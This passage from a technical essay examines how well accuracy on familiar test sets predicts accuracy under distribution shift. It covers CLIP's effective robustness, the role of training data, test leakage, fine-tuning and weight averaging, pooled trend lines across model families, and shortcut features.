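The two models had similar effective robustness, so CLIP's language model was not needed for that robustness. Captions still helped indirectly by making it possible to train on varied images that nobody had labelled by hand.

The contrastive loss did not explain the gain either. Three contrastive methods trained on ImageNet images showed little or no effective robustness. In more than a hundred experiments, changing the class descriptions raised effective robustness only where it lowered accuracy, and the increase was the same as mixing in random guesses would produce.

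The evidence on training-set size is less direct. Fang and colleagues relied on earlier results instead of running a new experiment. In those results, models trained on random subsets of a dataset stayed on the line. Those experiments made datasets smaller, whereas CLIP's training set was hundreds of times larger than ImageNet. But *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) later compared CLIP models trained on LAION subsets of 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion images, and all of them followed the same trend.

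Tu and colleagues measured accuracy on ImageNet images with particular features, such as an unusual pose or background, which is not quite the same as testing on a shifted dataset. They also found that models trained on LAION and models trained on OpenAI's collection formed separate trends. The LAION models did better on unusual shapes, while the models trained on OpenAI's collection did better on unusual poses and backgrounds. Replacing one huge web collection with another can therefore also raise the trend line for some features and lower it for others.

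### Adding a second reference test set

Shi and colleagues object that ImageNet accuracy is an unfair reference for models trained on other data. If a web-trained model was trained on few ImageNet-like pictures, its ImageNet accuracy understates its ability. Its point is then too far left on the plot, so it appears above the line.

The researchers tested 36 models trained on ImageNet and 13 trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the test set for both groups. When they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models. The order reversed when they replaced ImageNet accuracy with accuracy on a test set made from YFCC. Each group looked more robust when the researchers used the other group's data to measure in-distribution accuracy.

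Their solution is to use both accuracies. Let x₁ be a model's accuracy on ImageNet and x₂ its accuracy on a test set drawn from the web data. The new baseline is

logit(β(x₁, x₂)) = w₁ · logit(x₁) + w₂ · logit(x₂) + b,

which is a plane on logit axes and replaces the curve in the calculation of effective robustness. To build the second test set, they matched captions with ImageNet class names and held out a balanced selection of the images. To fit the plane, they trained models on parts of each dataset and on mixtures of the two.

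The formula also explains how new data can move a whole line. Suppose that for models trained on one source, logit(x₂) = logit(x₁) + c. Inserting this into the formula gives

logit(β) = (w₁ + w₂) · logit(x₁) + b + w₂c.

This is an ordinary baseline curve whose offset depends on c. Suppose w₁ = 0.6, w₂ = 0.3 and b = −0.5 (invented numbers), and c is −1 for ImageNet models and +1 for web-trained ones. At 80% on ImageNet, the ImageNet models would score 61% under shift and the web-trained models 74%. A forecast based only on the ImageNet models would be 13 points too low for the web-trained ones, although both groups lie exactly on the plane.

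With the second reference set, most of the apparent gain disappeared. The next table shows the effective robustness, in points, of the OpenCLIP models trained on LAION:

| Shifted test set | ImageNet only | ImageNet and LAION |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 4.70 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet-R | 39.80 | 7.49 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.92 | −1.31 |
| ObjectNet | 6.94 | −1.35 |
| Average | 22.59 | 1.30 |

Shi and colleagues had not used these models to fit the plane, so this result tests its predictions. For the 14 LAION models they trained, the average fell from 5.96 points to 0.00, and for their 13 YFCC models it fell from 2.59 to 0.77. Those results are less persuasive because they also used these models to fit the plane, and least squares keeps the average error close to zero.

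Classifiers trained on ImageNet show the same effect as CLIP. Their effective robustness on CIFAR-10.2 was 3.9 points with CIFAR-10 accuracy as the only reference, and 0.6 points with ImageNet accuracy included.

The method requires knowing the training data to build a matching test set. OpenAI never released CLIP's data, so nobody can compute this plane for the original models. The method also assumes that the two reference sets are closer to each other than either is to the shifted set.

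### Is it robustness?

Fang et al. and Shi et al. agree that web-trained models are above the ImageNet line because of their training data, but not on whether to call this robustness.

The plane seems better for forecasting. For the pool of ImageNet, LAION and mixed models, adding the second accuracy raised R² on ImageNet-R from 0.216 to 0.982. But if varied data teach a model to recognise many kinds of pictures, the model will also score higher on a test set drawn from those data, so controlling for that score may remove part of the benefit we want to measure. Someone who needs to classify drawings will care more that CLIP gets 42% of them right and a comparable ImageNet model less than 14%. Crabbé and colleagues mention Shi and colleagues' result but keep ImageNet as their reference, since most zero-shot CLIP models are clearly more robust by that standard.

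An experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues helps to show how much a low ImageNet score can explain. They trained CLIP on about 200 million LAION images, with and without ImageNet's training images, which added only 0.6% to the total:

| Test set | LAION | LAION and ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.1% | 68.7% |
| ImageNetV2 | 54.2% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.6% | 50.2% |
| ObjectNet | 44.8% | 44.0% |

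The added images raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.5 points and barely changed the results on sketches and ObjectNet. This fits the objection that the earlier ImageNet score had understated the model's ability. But the second model had trained on ImageNet and still scored about 36 points higher on sketches than the ImageNet line predicts. A lack of ImageNet training therefore explains only a small part of the difference on sketches. The model must also have learned something about sketches from the LAION images that it did not learn from ImageNet.

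### Similar images in the training data

LAION may contain the test images, or pictures very much like them. ImageNet-Sketch counts as shifted because its drawings differ from ImageNet's photographs, but LAION was collected from the web, which is full of drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION, compared with only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy also rose with similarity, from about 35% on sketches with no similar training image to as much as 69% on those with a copy in the data.

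To find out how much these images matter, they made LAION as dissimilar to the test set as ImageNet is:

1. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing the lists of numbers that a CLIP image encoder produces for them.
2. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
3. They removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that.
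4. They trained a new CLIP model on the remaining images.

For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the data. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The ImageNet line predicts about 14% at the new model's ImageNet accuracy of 68.3%, so the most similar images accounted for roughly 5 of the 36 points between that prediction and the original 50.2%. Removing similar images for six test sets at once lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 72.9% to 67.9%.

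This rules out close matches as the main explanation, but it doesn't show that CLIP could recognise drawings without having seen any. The procedure can remove a drawing of a dog that resembles a test image and leave many drawings of cats, or of dogs in another style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say they do not claim to measure performance on a truly unfamiliar domain. They think the scale and variety of LAION lead to more general features, but leave the question of which property matters to later work.

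The experiment is also a problem for the two-set baseline. Removing 4% of LAION lowered accuracy on sketches by more than 5 points, but it would probably change accuracy on a general LAION test set very little. If so, accuracies on two reference sets do not fully capture how the training data relate to the shifted set.

CLIP's web training data offered little help with handwritten digits. The model scored 88% on MNIST, less than a logistic regression on raw pixels, and Radford and colleagues found almost no similar images in its training data. In their view, CLIP does little about the underlying brittleness and relies on training data so varied that most test images will be familiar. Shi and colleagues later made a similar argument.

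The older benchmark ImageNet-C tests models on blur, compression and similar distortions, most of which already appear in web-collected training data. A rising score can therefore mean that models have become more robust or just that they have seen more blurry pictures, and a single trend across older and web-trained models would mix the two. *LAION-C* (2025), intended to replace ImageNet-C, introduces six distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to web-trained models. The best models matched or outperformed the best human observers on them.

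### Language models

Language models show a similar dependence on data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied a model's *loss*, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the actual text. For test questions, they measured the loss on the correct answer. They then plotted the losses on two datasets against each other and fitted

L_y = K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

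L_x and L_y are the two losses, and E_x and E_y are the lowest losses a model could reach with the given training data. The researchers first estimated these limits from curves of loss against model size and the amount of training text. They then held the limits fixed and fitted K and κ. Each configuration provided 200 to 800 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and the study used more than 6,000 in total.

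Next, they changed one factor at a time and measured the area between the new curve and the original one, over losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte of text:

| Changed factor | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 0.22 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Context length | 0.02 |
| Optimiser settings | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer (how the model splits up text) | 0.01 |

Changing the data moved the curve about ten times as far as any other change. The architectures included Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which processes text very differently. When both had about 420 million parameters and trained on the same version of The Pile, a large text collection, they had the same average validation loss, 3.41. Their average losses on the test questions were also almost the same, 4.68 for Llama and 4.70 for Mamba.

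Two Llama models of the same size were trained on different web texts, one on C4, a general collection, and the other on FineWeb-Edu. Both had an average validation loss of 3.58, but on the test questions the C4 model's average loss was 4.78 and the FineWeb-Edu model's was 4.04. Most of this difference came from MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, where the losses were 5.33 and 2.24. The C4 model did slightly better on two other tests. A forecast for MMLU based on models trained on C4 would therefore have been badly wrong for the FineWeb-Edu model, while a forecast for those two tests would have been roughly right.

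These results are for loss, and a loss curve does not directly give an accuracy curve. On one of the tests, Mamba's loss followed the formula well, but its accuracy was never better than chance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models with up to about 420 million parameters and also included downloaded models with up to 20 billion. They studied only standard pretraining, so later stages such as reinforcement learning might move the curves in other ways.

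### Leaked test questions

Test questions that end up in the training data can raise a model's accuracy on that test without raising its accuracy on new questions. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, has been online for years. People wrote GSM1k to check whether models had memorised those problems. Its problems are in the same style but new, so remembering answers from GSM8K does not improve a model's accuracy on it.

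Suppose a model can solve a share p of such problems and has memorised a share ℓ of GSM8K. If the memorised problems are typical, its accuracy on GSM8K is

x = ℓ + (1 − ℓ) · p,

while its accuracy on GSM1k stays at p. With p = 70% and ℓ = 20%, the model scores 76% on GSM8K and 70% on GSM1k. It seems to lose 6 points under shift even though it solves new problems of both kinds equally well. If GSM1k had leaked instead, the same model would seem unusually robust.

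Leakage can also produce a false forecast. The gap between the two scores is ℓ · (1 − p), which shrinks as models improve. With ℓ = 20%, a model that solves half of the problems scores 60% and 50%, and one that solves 90% scores 92% and 90%. A logit line through these two points crosses the diagonal at 99.6%. A forecaster would conclude that robustness is gradually improving, but the gap shrinks only because better models have less to gain from memorised answers.

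If both test sets leak into the training data to the same extent, the plot hardly shows it. On the ImageNetV2 curve, an ordinary model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet scores 68.8% on ImageNetV2. Memorising 10% of each test set would raise these accuracies to 82% and 71.9%, which would put the model only 0.6 percentage points above the curve.

Radford and colleagues checked whether CLIP's training data contained images from 35 test sets. They ran a duplicate detector and compared CLIP's accuracy on each full test set with its accuracy on the images without a detected duplicate. The median overlap was 2.2%, and removing the duplicates rarely changed the accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The largest apparent benefit from overlap was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs with an overlap of 12.1%.

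It was not possible to check how many duplicates the detector missed among 400 million images. Images with duplicates can also be easier or harder than the rest. In one video dataset, many of the duplicates were black frames from scene transitions, and accuracy was about 20 points lower on the overlapping part.

Still, copies are too rare to explain CLIP's lead of over 28 points on drawings. Even if CLIP recognised the 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images that are duplicated in its training data only because of the copies, this would have added at most 3.1 points. ImageNet models have a small advantage of the same kind on the horizontal axis, since ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of 2.7% of its standard test images.

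### Checks without access to the training data

Developers often keep their training data private, so a forecaster usually has to infer a change in the data from the models' results. The simplest check, which requires only the ability to run the models, is to repeat the plot with a different familiar test set on the horizontal axis. If the new models are above the old ones on one plot and below them on the other, as in the comparison of ImageNet and YFCC models, the training data have probably changed.

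It also helps to fit a separate line for each developer or known data source and compare the offsets, because a good fit to all models together can hide differences between groups. On ImageNetV2, a single line through the ImageNet, LAION and mixed models had an R² of 0.992, although the groups were about 2.6 points apart on average.

Leakage is easiest to rule out with test questions newer than the training data, which is why ObjectNet had no detectable overlap with CLIP's data. Older models should also be evaluated on the new test, because it may be harder than earlier ones.

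For image models, a public collection such as LAION can roughly substitute for the private training data. Evaluators can group the test images by their similarity to the nearest LAION image and compare accuracy across the groups. Common kinds of images may also be easier for any model, so the comparison should include a model trained only on ImageNet. If the new model's advantage over that model is much larger on images with close LAION matches, its accuracy under shift probably depends on having seen similar images.

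If a model's weights are public, its internal activations can also help show whether it was trained on varied data. Crabbé and colleagues computed the *kurtosis* of each model's last layer, which is high when a few activations are far larger than the rest. Many robust CLIP models had values much higher than 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution, while all the non-robust models were close to 3. High kurtosis is therefore some evidence of such training, but low kurtosis is only weak evidence against it, because CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet kept part of their robustness without high kurtosis.

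The forecast should allow for a change in training data, because we can't tell from any of these checks what data the next generation will use. One way is to add a scenario with a jump as large as CLIP's. For ImageNetV2, that means adding 0.22 on the logit scale, which raises the prediction at 90% ImageNet accuracy from 82.3% to 85.3%. This 3-point change is about ten times the variation caused by an uncertainty of 0.02 in the slope. For drawings, the jump would have to be more than six times as large on the logit scale.

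## When the model family or training method changes

A new architecture usually moves models along the baseline curve, even if it makes them much more accurate. How a pretrained model is *fine-tuned* (trained further on data for one task) matters more. Two fine-tuned copies of the same model can have almost the same in-distribution accuracy but differ by several points under shift.

### Architecture and size

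On CIFAR-10, random forests and deep networks fall on the same trend line, and Llama and Mamba language models trained on the same text have almost the same loss curves. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned transformers to mark the answer to a question in a passage. Encoder-only, decoder-only and encoder-decoder models were equally robust. Among GPT-2 and BERT models, effective robustness wasn't strongly correlated with size. The three types had different pretraining texts, so the comparison doesn't isolate architecture, but if architecture did affect robustness, differences in the data would have had to cancel out that effect to produce this result.

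*CNS-Bench* reports that architecture affects the accuracy drop among image models of similar size trained on the same data. However, these drops are not corrected for in-distribution accuracy, so the models could still all lie on one line. With that correction, larger models in the DeiT3 family did, if anything, slightly worse than expected (partial correlation −0.358).

*CLIMP* (2026) makes the strongest claim for architecture, concluding that it can matter more than the amount of data. Its best version of CLIP built on Mamba instead of a transformer averaged 35.2% on five ImageNet variants, 2.0 points more than the best transformer. But on one of the five, ImageNet-O, this model led every transformer by at least 8.0 points, which accounts for at least 1.6 points of its average lead. The Mamba models also led by about 3 points on ImageNetV2, while a transformer did best on ImageNet-R and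 ImageNet-A. Since these are raw accuracies and most of the average lead comes from one test set, this is weak evidence that Mamba models have their own baseline curve.

### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues followed individual models through fine-tuning. Most were Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are ResNets of several sizes pretrained on ImageNet, on the larger ImageNet-21k, or on JFT, a Google collection of 300 million images. They also used six older networks pretrained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to a wide ResNet-50. The procedure was:

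1. Fit a baseline curve to finished models.
2. Fine-tune a pretrained model on ImageNet or CIFAR-10.
3. After every pass through the training data, measure the model's accuracy on the standard and shifted test sets.
4. Compute the model's effective robustness.
5. Train the same architecture from random weights for comparison.

The models trained from random weights never showed significant effective robustness. The pretrained models rose above the curve and peaked partway through training. On CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, they then fell back to the curve as their in-distribution accuracy levelled off. Their accuracy under shift was still rising, but more slowly than the curve predicted. The pattern held for several learning rates and two loss functions, whether the researchers trained the whole network or only its last layer.

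The pretraining data affected the height of the peak. For BiT models pretrained on random subsets of JFT, the peak rose with the amount of data up to 32 million images and then levelled off. Andreassen and colleagues suspect it levelled off because every model had the same number of pretraining steps. Larger and more varied datasets generally gave higher peaks. Since models trained on random subsets of ImageNet stay on the line, extra data seem to help only if they come from a different source than the reference data.

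Specialising early also lowered the peak. Of two BiT models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the one with some additional training on ImageNet before fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 peaked about 1 point lower.

Larger networks mostly had higher peaks than smaller ones. The exception was the smallest BiT network pretrained on the smallest dataset, which peaked higher than both the larger networks pretrained on the same data and the same network pretrained on more data. Andreassen and colleagues could not tell whether this was a real effect or an accident of pretraining.

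The researchers also tried to keep the effective robustness from disappearing. One possible explanation for the loss was that the model forgets its pretraining. A ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet images back into the training kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% but did not make the model more robust. Neither keeping the 1,000 ImageNet classes as outputs nor gradually removing the easy images helped. Training only on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images raised effective robustness but lowered the final accuracy.

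A model that is never fine-tuned can keep its robustness. Andreassen and colleagues matched JFT's classes to ImageNet's by hand and tested a BiT model without any ImageNet training. It had about as much effective robustness as the best zero-shot CLIP model, although its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) instead attributes robustness to language training, because 14 of the 15 models in its comparison with the highest accuracy under shift were trained on images and text. That ranking uses raw accuracy and does not control for differences in training data, so the BiT result and the matched experiments of Fang and colleagues are better evidence.

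### Checkpoints and finished models

As a single pretrained model is fine-tuned, its checkpoints form a series of points above the baseline curve. Adding them to a fit of finished models therefore changes the slope. This is less of a problem for models trained from scratch on the reference data, because their checkpoints stay close to the line.

Suppose a pretrained model scores 70% on ImageNet and 60.3% on ImageNetV2 partway through fine-tuning, which puts it 3 points above the ImageNetV2 curve. It finishes on the curve, with 85% on ImageNet and 75.2% on ImageNetV2. (These numbers are invented, except for the curve.) A logit line through the two points has a slope of 0.78, compared with 0.92 for the curve. At 95% on ImageNet, the line predicts 88.7% on ImageNetV2, while the curve predicts 90.3%. An analyst would think ordinary models were falling further behind under shift, when one pretrained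 model had lost a temporary advantage.

Fully trained models can differ considerably in robustness even when only the learning rate changes. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a CLIP model for ten epochs at two learning rates, one ten times the other, with the same architecture, pretraining and fine-tuning data. The results differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift. A forecast for fine-tuned models should therefore include several training runs with different settings.

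### Averaging weights before and after fine-tuning

Wortsman and colleagues also found a simple way to recover much of the accuracy that fine-tuning costs under shift. Their method, *WiSE-FT*, averages the model's weights before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁,

where θ₀ stands for the zero-shot model's weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned model's. With α = 0 the result is the zero-shot model, and with α = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. Averaging two networks trained separately from random weights usually gives a useless model. It works here because the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high along the straight path between their weights.

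The table shows the results for a large CLIP model, with α = 0.5 for the average:

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

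Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on four of the five shifted sets. The averaged model was more accurate than the original on all five and slightly more accurate than the fine-tuned one on ImageNet.

Averaging restored only part of the effective robustness lost in fine-tuning, at least on ImageNetV2. Measured against the published logit curve, effective robustness was 5.8 points for the zero-shot model, −0.1 after fine-tuning and 1.8 after averaging. The upper limit on effective robustness is lower at high accuracy, but this explains only some of the difference between the zero-shot and averaged models, because the zero-shot model closed 49% of the gap between the curve and the diagonal and the averaged model closed 20%. The fine-tuned and averaged models are both beyond the 82.9% accuracy at which the fit's data end, and the raw line would give them 1.3 and 3.4 points instead.

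WiSE-FT also worked for other pretrained image models, including some that had not learned from captions, and has since spread to language models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports gains on maths problems from averaging early and late checkpoints, though it does not measure effective robustness. Weight averaging makes forecasting harder because developers can use it to move a model off the expected curve with weights they already have, without new data or a new architecture.

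### Pruned and augmented models

Pruning, which removes some of a network's weights, can also change the trend. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) studied three CIFAR-10 architectures after several pruning methods had removed between 50% and 95% of the weights. The architectures responded differently, so the researchers fitted a separate probit line to each. Only some shifts required separate lines. Brightness and contrast are similar changes, yet the architectures shared a line for only one of them.

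The most unusual results came from methods that search a randomly initialised network for a good subnetwork without training its weights. These models resisted high-frequency noise better, but the more accurate ones did worse on some kinds of noise. A forecaster who fitted a line to these results would predict that robustness falls as accuracy rises, based on a relation that holds for one kind of pruning.

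Data augmentation acted partly like a change in the training data. Models trained on noisy images did better under similar noise, while AugMix, which blends several altered versions of an image, helped with contrast changes and blur. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the spatial frequencies that each augmentation and each shift affect, and found that accuracy under shift was higher when the two matched more closely.

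They also looked for a better predictor of accuracy under shift than in-distribution accuracy. For CLIP models, they measured how much the predictions changed when the strength of an image's spatial frequencies was altered but its outlines were kept. This measure often explained at least 90% of the variation in accuracy under shift. But the 33 CLIP models were made by averaging weights from only three networks, so they are far from 33 independent data points. No single measure worked well across all models and shifts.

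### Different trends in question answering

Awadalla and colleagues compared more than 350 language models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. The familiar test was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the shifted score was an average over 15 other datasets. They used the F1 score, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one, and fitted the baseline to fully fine-tuned models. The models formed separate groups, depending on how they had learned the task:

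| How the model learned the task | Position relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, with an added layer that marks the answer | On it |
| The same, with few training examples | Close to it |
| Fine-tuning on a few examples to write the answer after a prompt | Above it |
| Examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning (*in-context learning*) | Well above it |
| No examples at all (zero-shot) | Well above it |

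The groups also contain different models, which might explain some of the differences. A better test uses the same GPT models with more and more training examples. As the number increased from 16 to 1,024, SQuAD scores rose and average effective robustness fell, much as it did for image models late in fine-tuning. Methods that train only a small number of weights made no noticeable difference, nor did two methods designed to improve robustness.

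Models with higher effective robustness did not necessarily answer the shifted questions better. The best fully fine-tuned model and the best in-context model scored about the same on them, although the fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. On SearchQA, a set of quiz questions, most zero-shot and in-context models had no advantage over the baseline.

Shi and colleagues object to using ImageNet accuracy as a reference for web-trained models. The same objection applies to the SQuAD scores of zero-shot models, which were not trained on SQuAD. This problem doesn't matter much for a forecast within one group, but it makes the distance between groups harder to interpret.

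### A 2026 comparison of multimodal models

Differences between families also appear in recent models that answer questions about images. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 of them under 133 image distortions. They did not fit a baseline curve, but several models had almost the same accuracy on unaltered images from MMBench, a multiple-choice test. The average losses below follow from their published figures:

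| Model | Unaltered images | Average loss | Distortions costing over a tenth of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 1.9 points | 3.8% |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 2.1 points | 4.5% |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 2.4 points | 4.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 3.3 points | 8.3% |

The InternVL model lost 1.4 points more than the smallest Qwen model despite a slightly higher starting accuracy. Parameter count does not explain the larger loss, because the Qwen model is half the size. Saxena and colleagues suggest that architecture plays a decisive role, but the families also differ in their training data, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

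The families ranked differently on MMMU-Pro, a harder test that depends less on the images. The largest Qwen model started at 40.7% there and lost 2.1 points on average, while the largest InternVL model started at 42.0% and lost 0.8. A correction for model family estimated on one test may therefore be wrong for another.

### How pooling creates a false crossing point

If two families have different baseline curves, one line fitted to both can have a slope that neither family has. This is a form of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a relation within groups changes when someone combines them. Suppose an older family follows

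logit(y) = 0.9 · logit(x) − 1.0

and a newer, more accurate one follows

logit(y) = 0.9 · logit(x) − 0.2.

With three models from each family, the invented results are:

| Family | In-distribution | Under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 62.2% | 36.6% |
| Older | 73.1% | 47.5% |
| Older | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| Newer | 81.8% | 76.0% |
| Newer | 88.1% | 83.2% |
| Newer | 92.4% | 88.6% |

Both slopes are below 1, so neither line has a crossing point above 50%. But the least-squares line through all six models is

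logit(y) = 1.38 · logit(x) − 1.32,

which meets the diagonal at 97.0%. Its r² is 0.93, so the fit looks good. A newer model with 97.0% in-distribution accuracy would actually score 94.9% under shift, and an older one 89.3%.

The slope is too steep because the pooled fit also uses the jump between the families. From one family's average to the other's, logit(x) rises by 1.0 and logit(y) by 1.7, which is a slope of 1.7. The pooled slope is a weighted average of this and the slope within families, with weights that depend on how much of the variation in logit(x) lies between families. In the example, that share is 60%:

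0.4 · 0.9 + 0.6 · 1.7 = 1.38.

The forecaster has mistaken one jump for steady progress. The forecast would be right only if each future family brought another jump of about the same size. If the newer family's line were lower than the older one's, pooling the two families would flatten the slope and could hide a real crossing point.

The two models at 81.8% differ by 17 percentage points under shift, which reveals the problem. Without such an overlap, the six data points could look like a single trend.

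### Separate offsets and held-out families

One remedy is to fit all families together but give each its own offset:

logit(y) = w · logit(x) + b_g,

where b_g is the offset of family g. This recovers the slope of 0.9 in the example, and each family then has its own crossing point at logit(x) = b_g/(1 − w), if it has one above 50% at all. The evidence on fine-tuning suggests grouping models by pretraining data and by how their training ended before grouping them by architecture. Very small groups cause a different problem, since a few models with similar accuracies say little about the slope.

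The common slope is itself an assumption. To test it, an analyst can fit the data again with a separate slope for each family and compare the sums of squared errors. Call these S₁ for the common slope and S₂ for separate slopes. With n models in k families, the test statistic is

F = [(S₁ − S₂)/(k − 1)] / [S₂/(n − 2k)].

A large F means that separate slopes improve the fit by more than chance would explain. With only six models in two families, F would have to exceed 18.5 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would miss most real differences. It's better to report the difference between the slopes with a confidence interval. The test also treats models as independent, so several checkpoints or weight averages from one network should not count as separate models.

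Separate offsets describe existing families, but the next generation may bring a new one. To estimate how wrong a forecast for an unseen family could be, the analyst can leave out one family at a time, fit the line to the others, and predict the results of the family left out. In the invented example, the older family's line predicts 69.0% under shift for the middle model of the newer family, which scores 83.2%. The error is 14 points, even though the scatter within each family is zero. With many families, the spread of such errors gives a realistic range for the error on the next family. The two families here give only two errors, of 0.8 logits in opposite directions, which are too few to estimate that range.

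## When the shifted test set does not follow the line

A baseline curve is worth extending only if accuracy under shift has a steady relation to in-distribution accuracy, and on some shifted test sets it doesn't. The curve for ImageNet-A bends sharply, and model accuracies on Camelyon17, which contains tissue samples from several hospitals, scatter widely. On other test sets, accuracy under shift falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. Much depends on how the shift affects the shortcuts that models have learned.

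### A shortcut that hurts under shift

A *shortcut feature* is correlated with the correct label in the training data but is unrelated to what the label means. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a Stanford HAI article, uses cows and camels as an example. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, a model may learn to call any animal on grass a cow.

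Suppose a classifier can use two cues. The animal's shape gives the right answer for 80% of the photographs in both test sets. The background gives the right answer for 90% of the familiar photographs but only 30% of the shifted ones, where most of the cows stand on sand. (All these numbers are invented.) A model that follows the background on a random share s of the images and the shape on the rest has

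x = 0.8 + 0.1 · s in-distribution and y = 0.8 − 0.5 · s under shift.

| Share decided by background | In-distribution | Under shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 25% | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| 50% | 85.0% | 55.0% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 30.0% |

These models lie exactly on a line, so r² is 1, but they lose five points under shift for each point they gain in-distribution. Ordinary training moves models along this line toward higher in-distribution accuracy and lower accuracy under shift. If both classes are equally common and the two cues err independently, no rule based on these cues can exceed 90% in-distribution, and always following the background reaches that limit.

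More generally, let a be the accuracy of the shape cue, p the accuracy of the background in-distribution and q its accuracy under shift. The slope is

(q − a) / (p − a).

With q = 85%, the slope is +0.5, and with q = 80%, the line is horizontal. So the same models can show a rising, flat or falling trend, depending on which photographs the shifted set contains.

The trend also depends on how the models differ. Suppose every model follows the background on 20% of the images, and newer models improve only at recognising shapes. If shape accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, in-distribution accuracy rises from 74% to 82%, and accuracy under shift from 62% to 70%, even though q is still 30%. A forecaster who had seen only these models would extend a rising line. The forecast would fail if the next generation improved by relying more on backgrounds.

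Colour is a shortcut of this kind in Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods stayed highly accurate when colour and label were linked as in training but did badly when the link was reversed. Adding more training data with the usual link left a wide gap, while adding some with a reversed link brought the worst result much closer to the median.

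Shortcuts in medical data can be harder to notice. Stanford HAI's article describes lung images in which patients with a collapsed lung often had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would miss untreated patients. Results on a shifted test set of treated patients from another hospital could still fit a line well, because the tube would predict a collapsed lung just as well there.

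A model can also use the source of an image as a shortcut. If half of the scans come from a hospital where 80% of patients are ill and half from one where 20% are, a model can reach 80% accuracy just by recognising the hospital and predicting the more common outcome there. If the two rates become equal, the same predictions are 50% accurate.

### Inverse trends in real datasets

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for such inverse correlations on Camelyon17. They used ten networks of the same architecture that differed only in their pretraining seed. They froze all but the last layer of each network and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly all ten networks, longer training went with slightly higher in-distribution accuracy and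 lower accuracy under shift.

In-distribution accuracy varied little across the models, so Teney and colleagues also trained a more varied set. They trained 24 last layers at once, with a penalty whenever two were sensitive to the same features. These models covered a much wider range of accuracies. The plots show a rising trend followed by a falling one, which suggests that accuracy under shift peaks and then declines as the model fits the familiar hospitals more closely.

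They found inverse trends to different extents on four of five further datasets:

- On a dataset of abstracts sorted into 172 subject categories, with test data from a different period, there was a clear trade-off both within training runs and between training methods.
- Waterbirds, a set of artificially combined birds and backgrounds, showed the same trade-off.
- For online comments labelled as toxic or not, the trade-off was pronounced when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network and minimal when they trained only the last layer.
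- For yearbook portraits, the trend was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.

On the fifth dataset, hospital records, the trend was mostly positive.

The yearbook result is the most difficult for a forecaster, because a line fitted to all the models would rise even though, among the best ones, higher accuracy on one test set already came with lower accuracy on the other. But most of the points in these studies come from stages of training or retrained layers, so they are weaker evidence about trends between separately developed model generations. For waterbirds and the comments, the shifted score is also accuracy on the worst group of examples, which can fall while average accuracy rises.

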